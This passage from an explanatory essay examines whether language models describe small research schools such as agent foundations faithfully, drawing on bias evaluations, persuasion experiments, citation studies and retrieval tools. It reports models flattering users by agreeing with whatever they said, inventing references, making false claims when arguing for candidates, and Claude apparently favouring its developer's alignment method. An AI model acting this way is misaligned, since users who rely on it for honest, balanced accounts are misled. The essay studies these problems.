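A model used to grade accounts of a research school could have the same problem. "Researchers disagree about how much theory AI safety needs" is neutral, polite and true, but no member of agent foundations would accept it as a statement of the school's view. A tester can check the model the same way as human judges, by including a few answers known to be bad, in this case evasive ones.

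Model graders may also prefer different kinds of argument than human readers do. *ARGUS* (2026), which presents a system for generating persuasive arguments, compared the reasons that model judges and people gave for their preferences. Models put more weight on complete structure, explicit reasoning and the density of evidence. People also valued a good story and natural writing. Both still preferred the same system overall. The difference in preferences could matter more when opposing sides argue in different styles, for example if one side relies on statistics and the other on tradition or personal experience.

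### Equal treatment and faithful statements

A model can treat two sides equally while misdescribing both in the same way. Suppose a user asks for the case for cutting immigration and then for the case for expanding it. The model writes four paragraphs and cites two studies for each. It argues for cuts because newcomers hold down wages and strain public budgets, and for expansion because they fill jobs and raise output. A grader comparing the answers for equal treatment would have every reason to pass them. But many people who want less immigration care most about social cohesion or respect for the law, and many who want more care most about refugees or the freedom to move. Neither group would accept economic costs and benefits as its reasons.

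Two faithful statements can also fail the test. The non-vegans in Brand and colleagues' experiment barely agreed with their own side's reasons, so a faithful account of their views might be short and lukewarm, while a faithful account of veganism would be much longer. To give both the same depth, a model would have to steelman the non-vegans' case instead of reporting it faithfully. Similarly, a grader looking for equally strong evidence on both sides could mark down a faithful account of agent foundations because it mentions no experiments, although Altair sees no need for any in his work.

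So a high even-handedness score is weak evidence that a model states both sides faithfully, but a low score is more informative. If a model writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it could probably have argued the second side better, and its users are getting a needlessly poor account of that view.

The score for opposing perspectives fits the ideological Turing test less well. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its answers, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (35%), Grok 4 (34%) and Llama 4 (31%). According to the September 2026 system card, Fable 5.1 did so more often than any other recent Claude model when it had the consumer app's system prompt. Acknowledging the other side helps a user who wants an overview of a debate. But a Republican explaining why she is a Republican doesn't usually stop to grant that Democrats have a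 point, so a caveat in the middle of her case would reveal the imitation. It might also misstate her view, if she thinks the objection is worthless. Models that improve on this measure could therefore get worse at speaking for an adherent, unless they keep their caveats outside the statement itself.

OpenAI's test also rewards a balanced voice. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from a principle in the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through a neutral version to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, then graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

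- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user has not asked for one side
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard, didn't score zero. The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions but more on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but acknowledges that this is partly because few people ask politically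 slanted questions.

None of these figures measures how well ChatGPT states a case on request. Under OpenAI's definition, covering only one side isn't bias if the user asked for that side. This rule is reasonable, since nobody should have to read a rebuttal they didn't request, but it means a model could argue one party's case well and the other's badly without getting a worse score for coverage. A grader that ignored the user's instructions might even mistake a first-person answer in an adherent's voice for the model's own opinion.

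OpenAI and Anthropic have measured different things, so their results can't be ranked against each other. Neither company's published test has conservatives judge the conservative answers and liberals judge the liberal ones, which would directly check Anthropic's stated aim.

### Whether models argue one side less accurately

Factual accuracy is one part of argument quality that researchers have compared across political sides. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The researchers told the model to be respectful and rely on facts. A second model with web search then rated the accuracy of the first model's statements from 0 to 100. The team later ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections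 in Canada and Poland, and one on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts.

| Contest | Side with less accurate statements | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Harris and Trump | Trump | 22.5 |
| Canada, Carney and Poilievre | Poilievre | 2.9 |
| Poland, Trzaskowski and Nawrocki | Nawrocki | 6.3 |
| Massachusetts, for and against legalisation | Neither | 1.0, not significant |

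(The Canadian figure is for OpenAI's GPT model when it could use facts. The Polish one covers GPT and DeepSeek.)

In all three elections, the model was less accurate when it argued for the right-leaning candidate. To check whether other models showed the same gap, Lin and colleagues had 12 of them write a first reply to 400 of the American participants. All 12 were less accurate when arguing for Trump, by an average of 48.7 points. The gap is this large partly because it covers only first replies, where the original system also made most of its errors. The researchers' statistical model implies that the original system's gap was about 35 points in the first message and about 9 by the fourth, mainly because its statements in favour of Trump became more accurate.

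A model's first answer may therefore be misleading about how well it can argue a side. This matters for tests that use a single prompt, such as the Paired Prompts test.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the research, suggests that the models know more about one side than the other. A model told to argue for a candidate may also repeat what the candidate and his or her supporters say, including their false claims, which would also fit the results. The gap was nearly eight times as large for Trump as for Poilievre, who is also a conservative, so it is unlikely to reflect a general inability to argue conservative positions. Its cause seems to depend heavily on the particular candidate and on what people have written about him. David Rand, one of the researchers, likewise told Scientific American that the models arguing for right-leaning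 candidates made more inaccurate claims, the pro-Trump model in particular.

The ratings came from a model, so Lin and colleagues checked them in two ways. On 207 online articles, a related model's average ratings correlated at 0.79 with those of professional fact-checkers, whose ratings correlated at only 0.62 with one another's. The researchers also showed 80 of the chatbots' statements, with the model's ratings, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, participants agreed with the rating of every statement, though often not strongly. Their mean agreement was 4.37 on a six-point scale with a midpoint of 3.5.

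Some of the published examples show that the ratings mix up falsehood with one-sidedness, which is to be expected from a speaker told to argue for a candidate. The rating model gave one paragraph praising Harris 0 out of 100 because it was "subjective and heavily biased", without having found a false claim. It gave a paragraph on Trump's economic record 25, partly for a one-sided choice of facts. This probably adds error on both sides and may not explain the gap between them. But a drop of 22.5 points doesn't mean that the model made 22.5% more false claims for Trump.

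A persuasive argument can be inaccurate, so a tester can't rely on persuasiveness to judge accuracy. Despite the difference in accuracy, the conversations favouring Trump still made people 2.2 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than the conversations favouring Harris did. The effect in the other direction was 3.1 points. Vargiu and Nai also describe a much larger experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 77,000 participants and 707 political issues. The models that gave the most information in their answers were the most persuasive and also made the most errors. Rand, who worked on both projects, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than truth. Models that make many claims seem to persuade people through the amount of information they give, and more of those claims are wrong.

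Accuracy is also different from fidelity. If most of a candidate's supporters give a false belief as a reason for their vote, a faithful statement of their view has to include it. A model that silently corrected the claim would make the argument more accurate but misreport the supporters' reasons. It can be both accurate and faithful by attributing the claim ("supporters say that crime has risen") and noting that it is false. The models in these experiments were speaking as advocates, so they stated such claims as facts. Fact-checking can find these errors, but only the candidate's supporters can say whether the argument gives their reasons.

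Those supporters may judge a statement partly by who they think wrote it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The conversations corrected the misconceptions, but the correction was 28% smaller among people who had first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. The participants weren't rating the model, so the study doesn't show how much the same suspicion would lower a rating. It is still a good reason to mix a model's statements with genuine ones and hide who wrote each, especially if the judges belong to a group that expects the model to be against them.

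## How models describe less-documented schools such as agent foundations

Developers train models on an enormous amount of writing by and about the American left and right. Agent foundations has a few dozen members, who publish mostly on forums, so some results about politics may not carry over to it. Results about a model's habit of adding caveats or drifting towards the middle probably do, because that habit comes from training that rewards a style of answer, whatever the subject. Results about what a model knows are less likely to carry over. A model that argues both sides of gun control well has learned from thousands of examples of each argument, many by people who believe it, so its success is poor evidence that it can state an argument that perhaps ten people have ever written down.

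Mistakes about a small school are also less likely to get corrected. Perhaps only Altair would notice if a chatbot misstated Altair's views. Millions of users could notice if it misstated what Republicans think, and developers look for such errors with tests like Anthropic's 1,350 pairs of prompts.

### Doing the research and describing it

A model can be useless at agent-foundations research and still describe the school well, much as a science journalist can explain a proof she could never have found. When researchers complain about models, they are mostly complaining about how poorly the models do the research.

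In 2024 Abram Demski, who works in agent foundations, gave a detailed account of using language models, based mainly on versions of Anthropic's Claude older than Claude 3. He found the models useful for programming but poor at mathematical philosophy, which puzzled him because both involve turning descriptions in ordinary language into formal ones. By default the models agreed enthusiastically with whatever he said and summarised his points back to him. When they reasoned at more length, they were usually wrong. When he asked for papers on a very niche topic, they usually made up the references, and he often couldn't tell until he searched for them. He said he had no systematic experiments to report.

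One commenter blamed scarce training data, since alignment is highly specialised. Another thought this plausible for the conceptual work but pointed out that many safety researchers spend much of their time on ordinary machine learning and mathematics, where data is plentiful. Others asked Demski about his prompts. He replied that he generally wrote many pages of loose thoughts, skimmed or ignored the model's replies because they were bad, and carried on. A commenter who had also never got anything out of long conversations had better luck asking a single question, rewording it and trying again.

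Demski also suggested an explanation based on his own expertise rather than the subject. Models help beginners more than experts, and he may be a better safety researcher than programmer. If he was right, a newcomer to agent foundations would find the same answers more helpful than he did, but would be less able to see what was wrong with them.

In 2026 someone asked on the forum LessWrong what current AI systems could do for agent foundations and similar theoretical work. A working researcher answered that a colleague tried to hand something to a model about once a day. The researcher said the models worked best as an improved search engine that could find relevant known facts. Occasionally they combined a few such facts to complete a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. They had also recently begun to speed up the pair's coding dramatically. For anything novel, they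 were still almost always useless and strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. The researchers had not decided whether the newest models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, were any different. They were still stress-testing both and could say only that the new models were better at what earlier ones already did fairly well. Both companies have since released newer models.

This testimony is more encouraging about models' ability to describe a school than it first appears. Describing a school mostly requires surfacing what its members have already written, which is the one thing the researcher said models did well.

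The low opinion of novel work contrasts with results in mathematics from the same year. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, and helped solve problems that had long been open. So models can produce at least some kinds of new theory.

Feedback may explain the difference. In a later discussion, Demski argued that models are fluent where knowledge already exists or where people can give good feedback, and that they extrapolate badly elsewhere. Nobody can check whether a definition of agency captures the right thing in the way a computer can check a proof. In *Agent foundations*, Altair makes the related point that once people had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to engineer, they could make progress on important questions without checking with reality.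 Models have become very good at the kind of work that follows such a definition, but his school is still looking for one.

Alignment researchers do not seem to have judged a model's account of their own school in any published test. It is therefore a hypothesis that models are unfair to agent foundations, and the evidence for it is indirect. Most of the evidence concerns ways a model could misrepresent any small group, and some of these are much better supported than others.

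### Few texts

If a model has seen little about a topic, it may not have learned it. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how much this matters by having 38 models list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference on whether it matched a real work and whether it was relevant, and multiplied the two. For 16 models of known size, the scores roughly followed this formula:

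quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions (parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. By this formula, a model with 400 billion parameters would score about 0.77 on a topic with 300,000 works and 0.45 on one with 300. A model ten times larger would score as well on a topic with about 1,600 times fewer works. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in the scores, so much also depends on other things, such as how developers choose their training data.

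The scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the experiment, had almost no correlation with the number of works on a topic (0.02 across all 24 topics, compared with a median of 0.55 for the 38 models). Smith and colleagues explain that nearly all its references were correct whatever the topic. It did score much lower on preventing school dropout in rural areas (0.43), which has 32 works, than on climate change (0.90), which has about 1.2 million. The strongest models may therefore do badly only on very obscure topics.

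It is hard to say how obscure agent foundations is by this measure. A survey of technical AI safety research in 2025 listed eight names under the heading, without claiming to be complete, and ten outputs, some papers and some forum posts. LessWrong's page on the topic starts its reading list with two posts from 2018 and one from 2022. The longest, *Embedded Agency*, takes 54 minutes to read. Smith and colleagues counted scholarly works, so their S would leave out most of this writing and the comments underneath it. A model could have learned a lot from those comments and still have seen only a few first-hand statements of the school's main reasons.

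Listing references is also a different skill from explaining an argument. A model may explain Altair's argument well and still get the title of his post wrong.

A model may fail to produce something it has learned when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the text that preceded it in the original article, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. The table gives the results for Gemini-3-Pro, an older Google model, on facts from the least and most visited fifths of the pages.

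| Gemini-3-Pro | Least visited pages | Most visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts known without reasoning first | 63.3% | 84.6% |

The model had stored nearly all the rare facts but could not reliably retrieve them. When it could reason before answering, the gap in the second row shrank from 21 points to 12.5. If the same holds for research schools, a model might correctly supply a premise when completing a paragraph from Altair's post but omit it when a newcomer asks what agent-foundations researchers think of experiments.

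Most of the models also did worse when a question started from the end of the original statement and asked for its beginning. GPT-5, for instance, correctly answered questions about 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. This may be another reason a school's name makes a poor prompt, since members often argue without mentioning it. But Calderon and colleagues tested short facts with a single right answer, from a source that developers are likely to favour in training. Forum writing might be harder to recall, and arguments might be even harder.

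Some of what members know may never have been written down. Altair says his information about agents comes from the decades he has lived and from "intensive interactions with other researchers". If members share part of their reasoning only in conversation, a model can't learn it from their posts.

### Famous papers and missing disagreements

A model may also know a small school's work and still cite something more famous. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the genuine references from ten models had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, depending on the model, while the medians for the fields in question were between 50 and 100. Smaller models cite even more famous work. Among the references that Smith and colleagues confirmed as real, the median was 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

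Agent foundations work often appears in forum posts, which rarely collect many academic citations, so a model that favours highly cited work could leave the school out of a general account of AI alignment. When a user asks about the school by name, the model is more likely to favour the school's own classics. Work takes time to become famous, so a model that relied on MIRI's best-known publications would describe the field as it was some years ago. This would resemble the mistake about Dennett's views on machine beliefs.

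Researchers disagree about whether models prefer older work. Jiangen He (2025), in *Who Gets Cited?*, summarises earlier experiments in which models favoured recent papers as well as famous ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, found that models preferred older papers, most strongly when disagreeing with the work they cited.

Liu and colleagues also studied how models describe the papers they cite, which may be the more serious problem for a school with a dissenting view. They took 1,746 conference papers on language processing and removed the sentences containing citations, nearly 64,000 in all. Six models, all now old, filled the gaps with their own sentences and citations, using the sentences on either side, the section heading and some details of the paper. Another model then labelled each original and replacement sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting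 with it or only mentioning it.

| | Human sentences | Models' sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 21% | 20% to 41% |
| Contrasting | 19% | 11% to 17% |

When the human-written sentence expressed contrast, the model's replacement did so only 35% to 51% of the time and expressed support 12.5% to 31% of the time. Replacements changed support to contrast in only 4% to 8% of cases.

Some loss of criticism was inevitable because the models had to guess the purpose of the missing sentence, but guessing doesn't explain the whole pattern. Most citations are neutral, so a model that fell back on the most common kind would have written fewer supporting sentences as well as fewer contrasting ones. Instead, five of the six models wrote more supporting sentences than the human authors. A second model judge found even fewer contrasting sentences than the first, and three human annotators saw the same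 trend. Giving GPT-5.1, one of the six, live web search barely changed its tone, so the problem was not that it couldn't find the right papers.

The experiment covered one field and asked for single sentences, so its results might not extend to a page-long account of a school. If they do, accounts of agent foundations would be distorted more than most, because much of the school's position is a disagreement with other alignment researchers about what they can learn from current models. A model that turned this disagreement into support would describe theory and experiment as complementary.

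Liu and colleagues also found that human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases where the researchers could trace the connection, while models did so in under 2%. This difference could affect how models describe a small school, whose members have few people to cite except each other. A model that cites more distant authors might place the school's work in a wider context, but the result would look less like what its members would write.

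### Descriptions by outsiders

Models can describe a group the way outsiders portray it, and a small school's members are easily outnumbered by outsiders. The long critical reply to Altair's post, mentioned earlier, is one example of how this happens. Other exchanges on the same forums contain short descriptions that would be even easier for a model to repeat.

In one exchange, a critic said that agent foundations works by reasoning about idealised superintelligent systems. Someone in the field replied that this was not how they worked. They granted that some work fit this description, but said that as far as they knew it wasn't most of what several well-known researchers, including Demski, did either. They added that agent foundations was not yet a cohesive field and that its existing work was hard to understand. So the critic had failed a small, unplanned ideological Turing test, even though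 the description sounds informed and a newcomer would have no reason to question it.

Another commenter attributed three assumptions to agent-foundations research from before language models. The first was that an AI system's way of making decisions can be separated from its model of the world. The second was that the decision-making part is much simpler and that people can understand it. The third was that as systems become more powerful, their decisions approach a theoretical ideal that researchers can write down briefly. The commenter said that none of these had turned out to be true of language models.

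People who did the older work might accept some of this list. But the list is presented with a refutation, and a model that learned the two together could describe the school as a set of failed predictions. That description would omit a premise central to Altair's case, that language models do not display what he is studying.

Critics also tend to list a school's assumptions, so their version is closer in form to the answer a user wants. Nobody has counted how much of the writing about agent foundations comes from critics, and a developer's choice of training data could change their share of what a model learns from. A model also doesn't have to repeat the most common description. The two exchanges show only that confident outside descriptions exist and that at least one member rejected one of them.

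### A developer's own methods

Near the end of his 2024 account, Demski described behavior closer to unfairness. Whenever he talked to Claude about problems in AI alignment, it tried to bring in Constitutional AI as the solution. Constitutional AI is a method Anthropic uses to train Claude, in which a model helps to judge answers against a written list of principles. Demski wrote that Claude's arguments for the relevance of Constitutional AI were sometimes incoherent, but that Claude clearly understood it was an idea about alignment and was enthusiastic about it.

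He found Claude enthusiastic and defensive about the kind of empirical safety work done at Anthropic. In one conversation, it argued passionately for understanding a neural network "weight by weight" rather than taking a more theoretical approach. He could no longer find that conversation when he wrote about it.

Demski believed that Anthropic had only wanted Claude to know some basic facts about itself. He wondered whether Claude had learned from human writing that people tend to defend their own profession or country. He also considered a more innocent explanation, that people who explain an idea in depth are usually keen on it, and Claude had learned to write like them. A commenter thought the enthusiasm came directly from the training method, which rewards a model for agreeing with its written principles.

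This is the only testimony here about how a model treats rival approaches to alignment, and it is weak because it comes from one user talking to old models and the key conversation is missing. The suspicion behind it is still reasonable, since developers' choices can unintentionally give a model particular views.

A model can be biased towards one method and still describe another accurately. It might recommend Constitutional AI at every opportunity and still explain correctly why Altair wouldn't be satisfied by it. The bias would harm a reader who asked for a comparison, because the model could present the best arguments for Constitutional AI but only a perfunctory summary of the alternative.

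Comparing models from different companies would reveal a model's preference for its own developer's technique. If only Claude kept bringing up Constitutional AI, its training would be the likely cause. A preference for experiments that all the models shared would be harder to trace. The large developers all study their own models by experiment, so their models could all favour the empirical school, and a user who compared them would find that they agreed. The models might also agree because most published work on alignment is empirical, even if no developer favoured it.

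### Guessing where knowledge is missing

A gap in a model's knowledge does less harm if the model's answers acknowledge it. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, models often invent answers to questions about such facts. The made-up references Demski encountered were an example, and models still differ widely in how often they invent answers.

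The testing company Artificial Analysis measures the habit with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience*, the models answer without search tools or supplied texts, so the test depends on what they can recall. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company calls its measure of guessing the hallucination rate:

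hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partial + unattempted answers)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the correct one. It leaves out the questions the model gets right, so a model can know a great deal and still have a high rate.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page with the results from autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, 68%, but is not among the three models that guess least. OpenAI's models have guessed much more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (These two figures come from before the company removed questions that had become too easy, so they are only roughly comparable with Google's.)

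The difference in hallucination rates matters most on subjects that models know little about. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 90 out of 100 questions about American politics and 40 out of 100 about a small research school. If one has a hallucination rate of 4% and the other 51%, they would give about 0.4 and 5 wrong answers on politics, and about 2 and 31 on the school. A user who tried both only on politics might not notice much difference between them.

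This calculation assumes that each model guesses at the same rate on every subject, which may not be true. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities, and none of these categories is about schools of AI alignment. A model also has less need to decline when asked to explain a school, because it can leave out a premise it can't supply and still write a fluent paragraph, without inventing a paper or a date that somebody could look up.

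A model may well fill gaps in its knowledge of a school with ideas from a better-known rival, as when some models completed Nozick's theory with principles from Rawls. For agent foundations, the obvious source is empirical alignment. A model that doesn't know why Altair runs no experiments could then produce something like the empirical researcher's steelman. That account would contain no invented facts for a newcomer to catch.

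## Ways to get a more faithful statement from a model

A user who suspects that a model has misdescribed a school can ask a better question, give the model the school's texts, check the answer against those texts, ask members to correct it, or have the model trained on their corrections. Each step takes more effort than the one before, mostly in members' time, which is scarce in a small school.

### Better instructions

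A request for "the agent foundations view" leaves the model to choose the topic and to decide how much to improve the argument. A more specific request might read:

> Researchers in agent foundations run few experiments on current models, and many empirical alignment researchers think this is a mistake. Explain the agent foundations researchers' own reasons in the terms they use, including any premise they would find too obvious to mention. Say where they disagree with each other and what would change their minds. If you don't know, say so. Put objections and any improvements of your own under separate headings after the statement.

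Naming the dispute makes it harder for the model to fill the answer with goals that everyone in alignment shares. Asking about disagreements discourages it from inventing a typical member who holds every typical opinion. Asking what would change a researcher's mind requires the model to connect premises to conclusions, which it can avoid in a fluent summary. The separate headings keep any steelman out of the statement. A model can repeat the school's terms without using them correctly, so it helps to ask for a plain explanation of each one. It also helps if users leave out their own opinion, since Demski found that models agreed with whatever he said.

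No published experiment seems to have tested a request like this with adherents as judges. The nearest evidence, from political summaries, suggests that prompting alone achieves little. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, gave a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, opinion pieces from the American left and right and asked it to summarise one side's perspective. Human annotators then compared the key points in each summary with those in that side's own texts. The table gives the average number per summary.

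| Method | Key points included | Key points omitted | Unsupported points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain request | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| The model criticises and revises its own draft | 1.41 | 2.91 | 0.79 |
| Several copies of the model debate | 1.37 | 2.97 | 0.74 |
| Best of nine drafts, chosen by another model | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Training on the model's own better drafts | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

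The model left out most of the key points even though it was given the texts. When it criticised and revised its own draft, it included less than a tenth of a point more. Methods like this make a model reconsider its answer without telling it what to look for, so asking for premises and disagreements might work better. Newer models might also do better.

Instructions also can't supply a premise that the model fails to recall. Letting the model reason before it answers may help it recall the premise, as it did with rare facts in Calderon and colleagues' experiment. If reasoning doesn't help, asking for the school's internal disagreements may lead the model to make some up.

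### The school's own texts

If the user supplies what members have written, the model depends much less on its memory. A chatbot called Stampy, on the website AISafety.info, does this for AI safety as a whole. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, it gives a human-written answer from the site if there is one and otherwise generates an answer from a collection of articles and posts. The site's volunteers built it on an earlier tool by three students at McGill University, who describe their version in *Introducing AlignmentSearch*. Developers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation. As the students' post and the chatbot's launch post, *AI Safety Chatbot*, explain, it works like this:

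1. A program collects the articles and stores them with their authors and titles.
2. It splits them into short blocks. The students used about 220 tokens, or roughly 160 words.
3. An embedding model turns each block into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that blocks with similar meanings get similar vectors.
4. When a user asks a question, the program turns it into a vector as well and finds the blocks whose vectors are closest.
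5. It puts those blocks into a prompt, together with the question and instructions for citing sources.
6. A language model writes an answer from the blocks, with links to the originals.

A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a block's vector b:

similarity = (q · b) ÷ (|q| |b|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

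The students stored the author's name with every block, so a search for Paul Christiano's view of interpretability research can return paragraphs he wrote about it that don't mention him. Labelling blocks by school could help in the same way, since members often argue without naming their school.

The students thought their tool made ChatGPT's answers much better, and sometimes better than those of the stronger GPT-4, but they reported no measurements. One user posted the answer the tool gave when asked why people think AI is an existential risk. The answer had citations throughout but left out the reasoning behind the concern. It mentioned that a self-improving superintelligence might turn people into paper clips, without explaining why it would, then moved on to people who doubt the risk and to the need for more research.

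More careful evaluations of retrieval have had mixed results. *OpenScholar* (2024) describes a system that searches scientific papers. Experts compared its answers with 108 answers written by other experts and preferred the system's 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o, and 51% of the time when it used a much smaller model. Without retrieval, GPT-4o often gave inaccurate or non-existent citations. But an expert can prefer an answer because it covers more or is better organized, even if it misstates a researcher's position in a way that researcher would reject.

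Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, came closer to that situation by having scientists judge answers about their own papers. Ten scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center each wrote twelve questions about three papers they had authored. The system that answered them used Mixtral 8x7B, a small and old model, so current ones would probably do better. All ten scientists found answers that misinterpreted a paper, and eight found answers that missed its main point. Some of the errors would have been hard for anyone else to notice. One scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and got a mostly true account of their properties and uses. The system also drew on the model's training data, although it was instructed to use only the papers. When the papers come from a small school, this could reintroduce a rival school's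 ideas into the answers.

Retrieval can also return text from the wrong side of a dispute, since a block from either side may resemble the question. The long critical comment under Altair's post, for example, is at least as much about experiments as the post itself. Short blocks can separate a conclusion from its premise. If a user asks why Altair runs no experiments, the program might find the paragraph where he says he runs none but miss the one about Turing, which explains how he thinks progress happens without them.

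For a school with only a few important texts, pasting in whole posts is simpler than searching. Early chatbots couldn't take in much text at once, but the limit grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2024, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*

A school's adherents should choose the texts that represent it. You can ask them in one email which three or four pieces they would give a newcomer, and which well-known piece no longer represents them. The second question matters because outsiders can't easily tell which papers a field has stopped taking seriously. AlignmentSearch instead used readers' votes, excluding LessWrong posts with a negative score. That removes some poor writing, but the voters on a forum include the school's critics.

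The order of the texts can also affect the summary. Deas and McKeown (2024), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, gave eleven models, all now old, a mixture of left-wing and right-wing passages and asked for a summary of each side. The better models mostly drew on passages from the correct side. But every model took more from the first passage than from later ones, and even the best did this more than human writers. A user can run the request twice, changing the order of the texts, and look for reasons that appear in only one answer.

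Deas and McKeown also had political science students rate how accurately 80 summaries from each of three models, and 80 written by people, reflected the passages. GPT-4o scored highest, with 3.2 to 3.5 for the side's attitude, what the attitude was about, how strongly the side held it and how far its members agreed, but only 2.9 for the reasoning. The other two models and the human writers also scored lowest on reasoning. So even when a model is given the texts, its summary of a side's conclusions is likely to be more reliable than its summary of the reasons for them.

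### Checking each sentence against the texts

The next step is to mark each sentence of the model's answer as stated, implied or added. A sentence is stated if a passage in the texts says the same thing, and the checker copies out that passage. It is implied if it follows from the texts, and the checker writes down the missing step. Otherwise it is added. Someone with no prior knowledge of the school can do this, though it takes some patience.

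The check is still needed when a model links to its sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which human evaluators found hallucination rates of 41% when models cited sources as they wrote and 37% when the models added citations afterwards. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that leading models answering scientific questions often failed to ground their answers in the papers they cited, although the answers scored well on standard quality measures.

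Suppose a user asks why agent foundations researchers run so few experiments and gets the three sentences in the table. These sentences are invented, and the marks compare them with Altair's post.

| Sentence in the draft | Mark | What the post says |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations researchers develop mathematical theories of agency. | Stated | Altair wants to find the right concepts and prove theorems about them. |
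| Because advanced AI may pose risks, they want to understand agents before anyone builds powerful ones. | Implied, but softened | Very powerful agents would be fatally dangerous by default, so building one to study isn't worth the risk. |
| They see their work as complementary to experiments on current models. | Added | Such experiments can help other parts of AI safety, but Altair finds it hard to think how they would be relevant to his own work. |

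The marks catch the word "complementary", but they can't show what the draft leaves out. For that, the checker also has to go in the other direction, listing the main points of the texts and looking for each one in the answer. Ri and colleagues measured both. If a text makes five key points, and a summary contains three of them and one unsupported point, then

coverage = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%

faithfulness = 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%

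Faithfulness here means agreement with the texts, and adherents may still reject a summary that has it. In their experiment, the model omitted about four key points for every unsupported one it added. Some omissions were inevitable because the summaries were short, but the result suggests that a checker who looks only for additions will miss the more common error. In the illustration, the draft omits Altair's premise that current models do not display what he is trying to understand.

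Listing the main points is also the harder half of the job. When Ri and colleagues had pairs of annotators mark up the same material, the annotators' choices overlapped by 92% for the summaries but only 67% for the original texts. An adherent of the school could decide in a few minutes which points matter.

Another model can check several drafts and choose the best one. This is the fourth method in the table of political summaries, where it helped more than self-criticism, but the summaries still left out most of the key points. Automatic checkers can also be badly wrong. Deas and McKeown describe two summaries, one for each party's view of Attorney General William Barr's congressional testimony, neither of which contained a noticeable error. AlignScore, a program that measures agreement with a source, gave the Republican side's summary 94.4 out of 100 and the Democratic side's 0.8. Ri and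 colleagues later found AlignScore one of the better measures of its kind, so it may be useful for comparing methods over hundreds of summaries, but a low score is not enough reason to reject a single statement.

Human checkers also miss errors. Only one of the NASA scientists noticed invented citation details when reading freely, but at least five more found some when they had a checklist of possible errors. Even a careful checker can only compare an answer with what members have published, which won't reveal that they have changed their minds or that they think a certain post is badly worded.

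### Corrections by adherents

Only adherents can fill that gap. The user sends them the draft, they write down what is wrong or missing, and the model revises it using their comments. In the illustration, an adherent might reply that "may pose risks" is far too weak, that "complementary" is simply false, and that the draft never gives the main reason. The model could then produce this:

> We are trying to work out what an agent is, whatever it is made of. We run few experiments because current models do not display what we want to understand, and agents that would display it are fatally dangerous by default. We think people already have the information they need about agents but do not yet understand it, so we look for the right concepts and try to prove theorems about them. Researchers with other questions may learn a lot from experiments on current models.

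The adherent's comments here are also invented, so a real adherent might still object. A likely objection is to the word "we", because Altair wrote only for himself.

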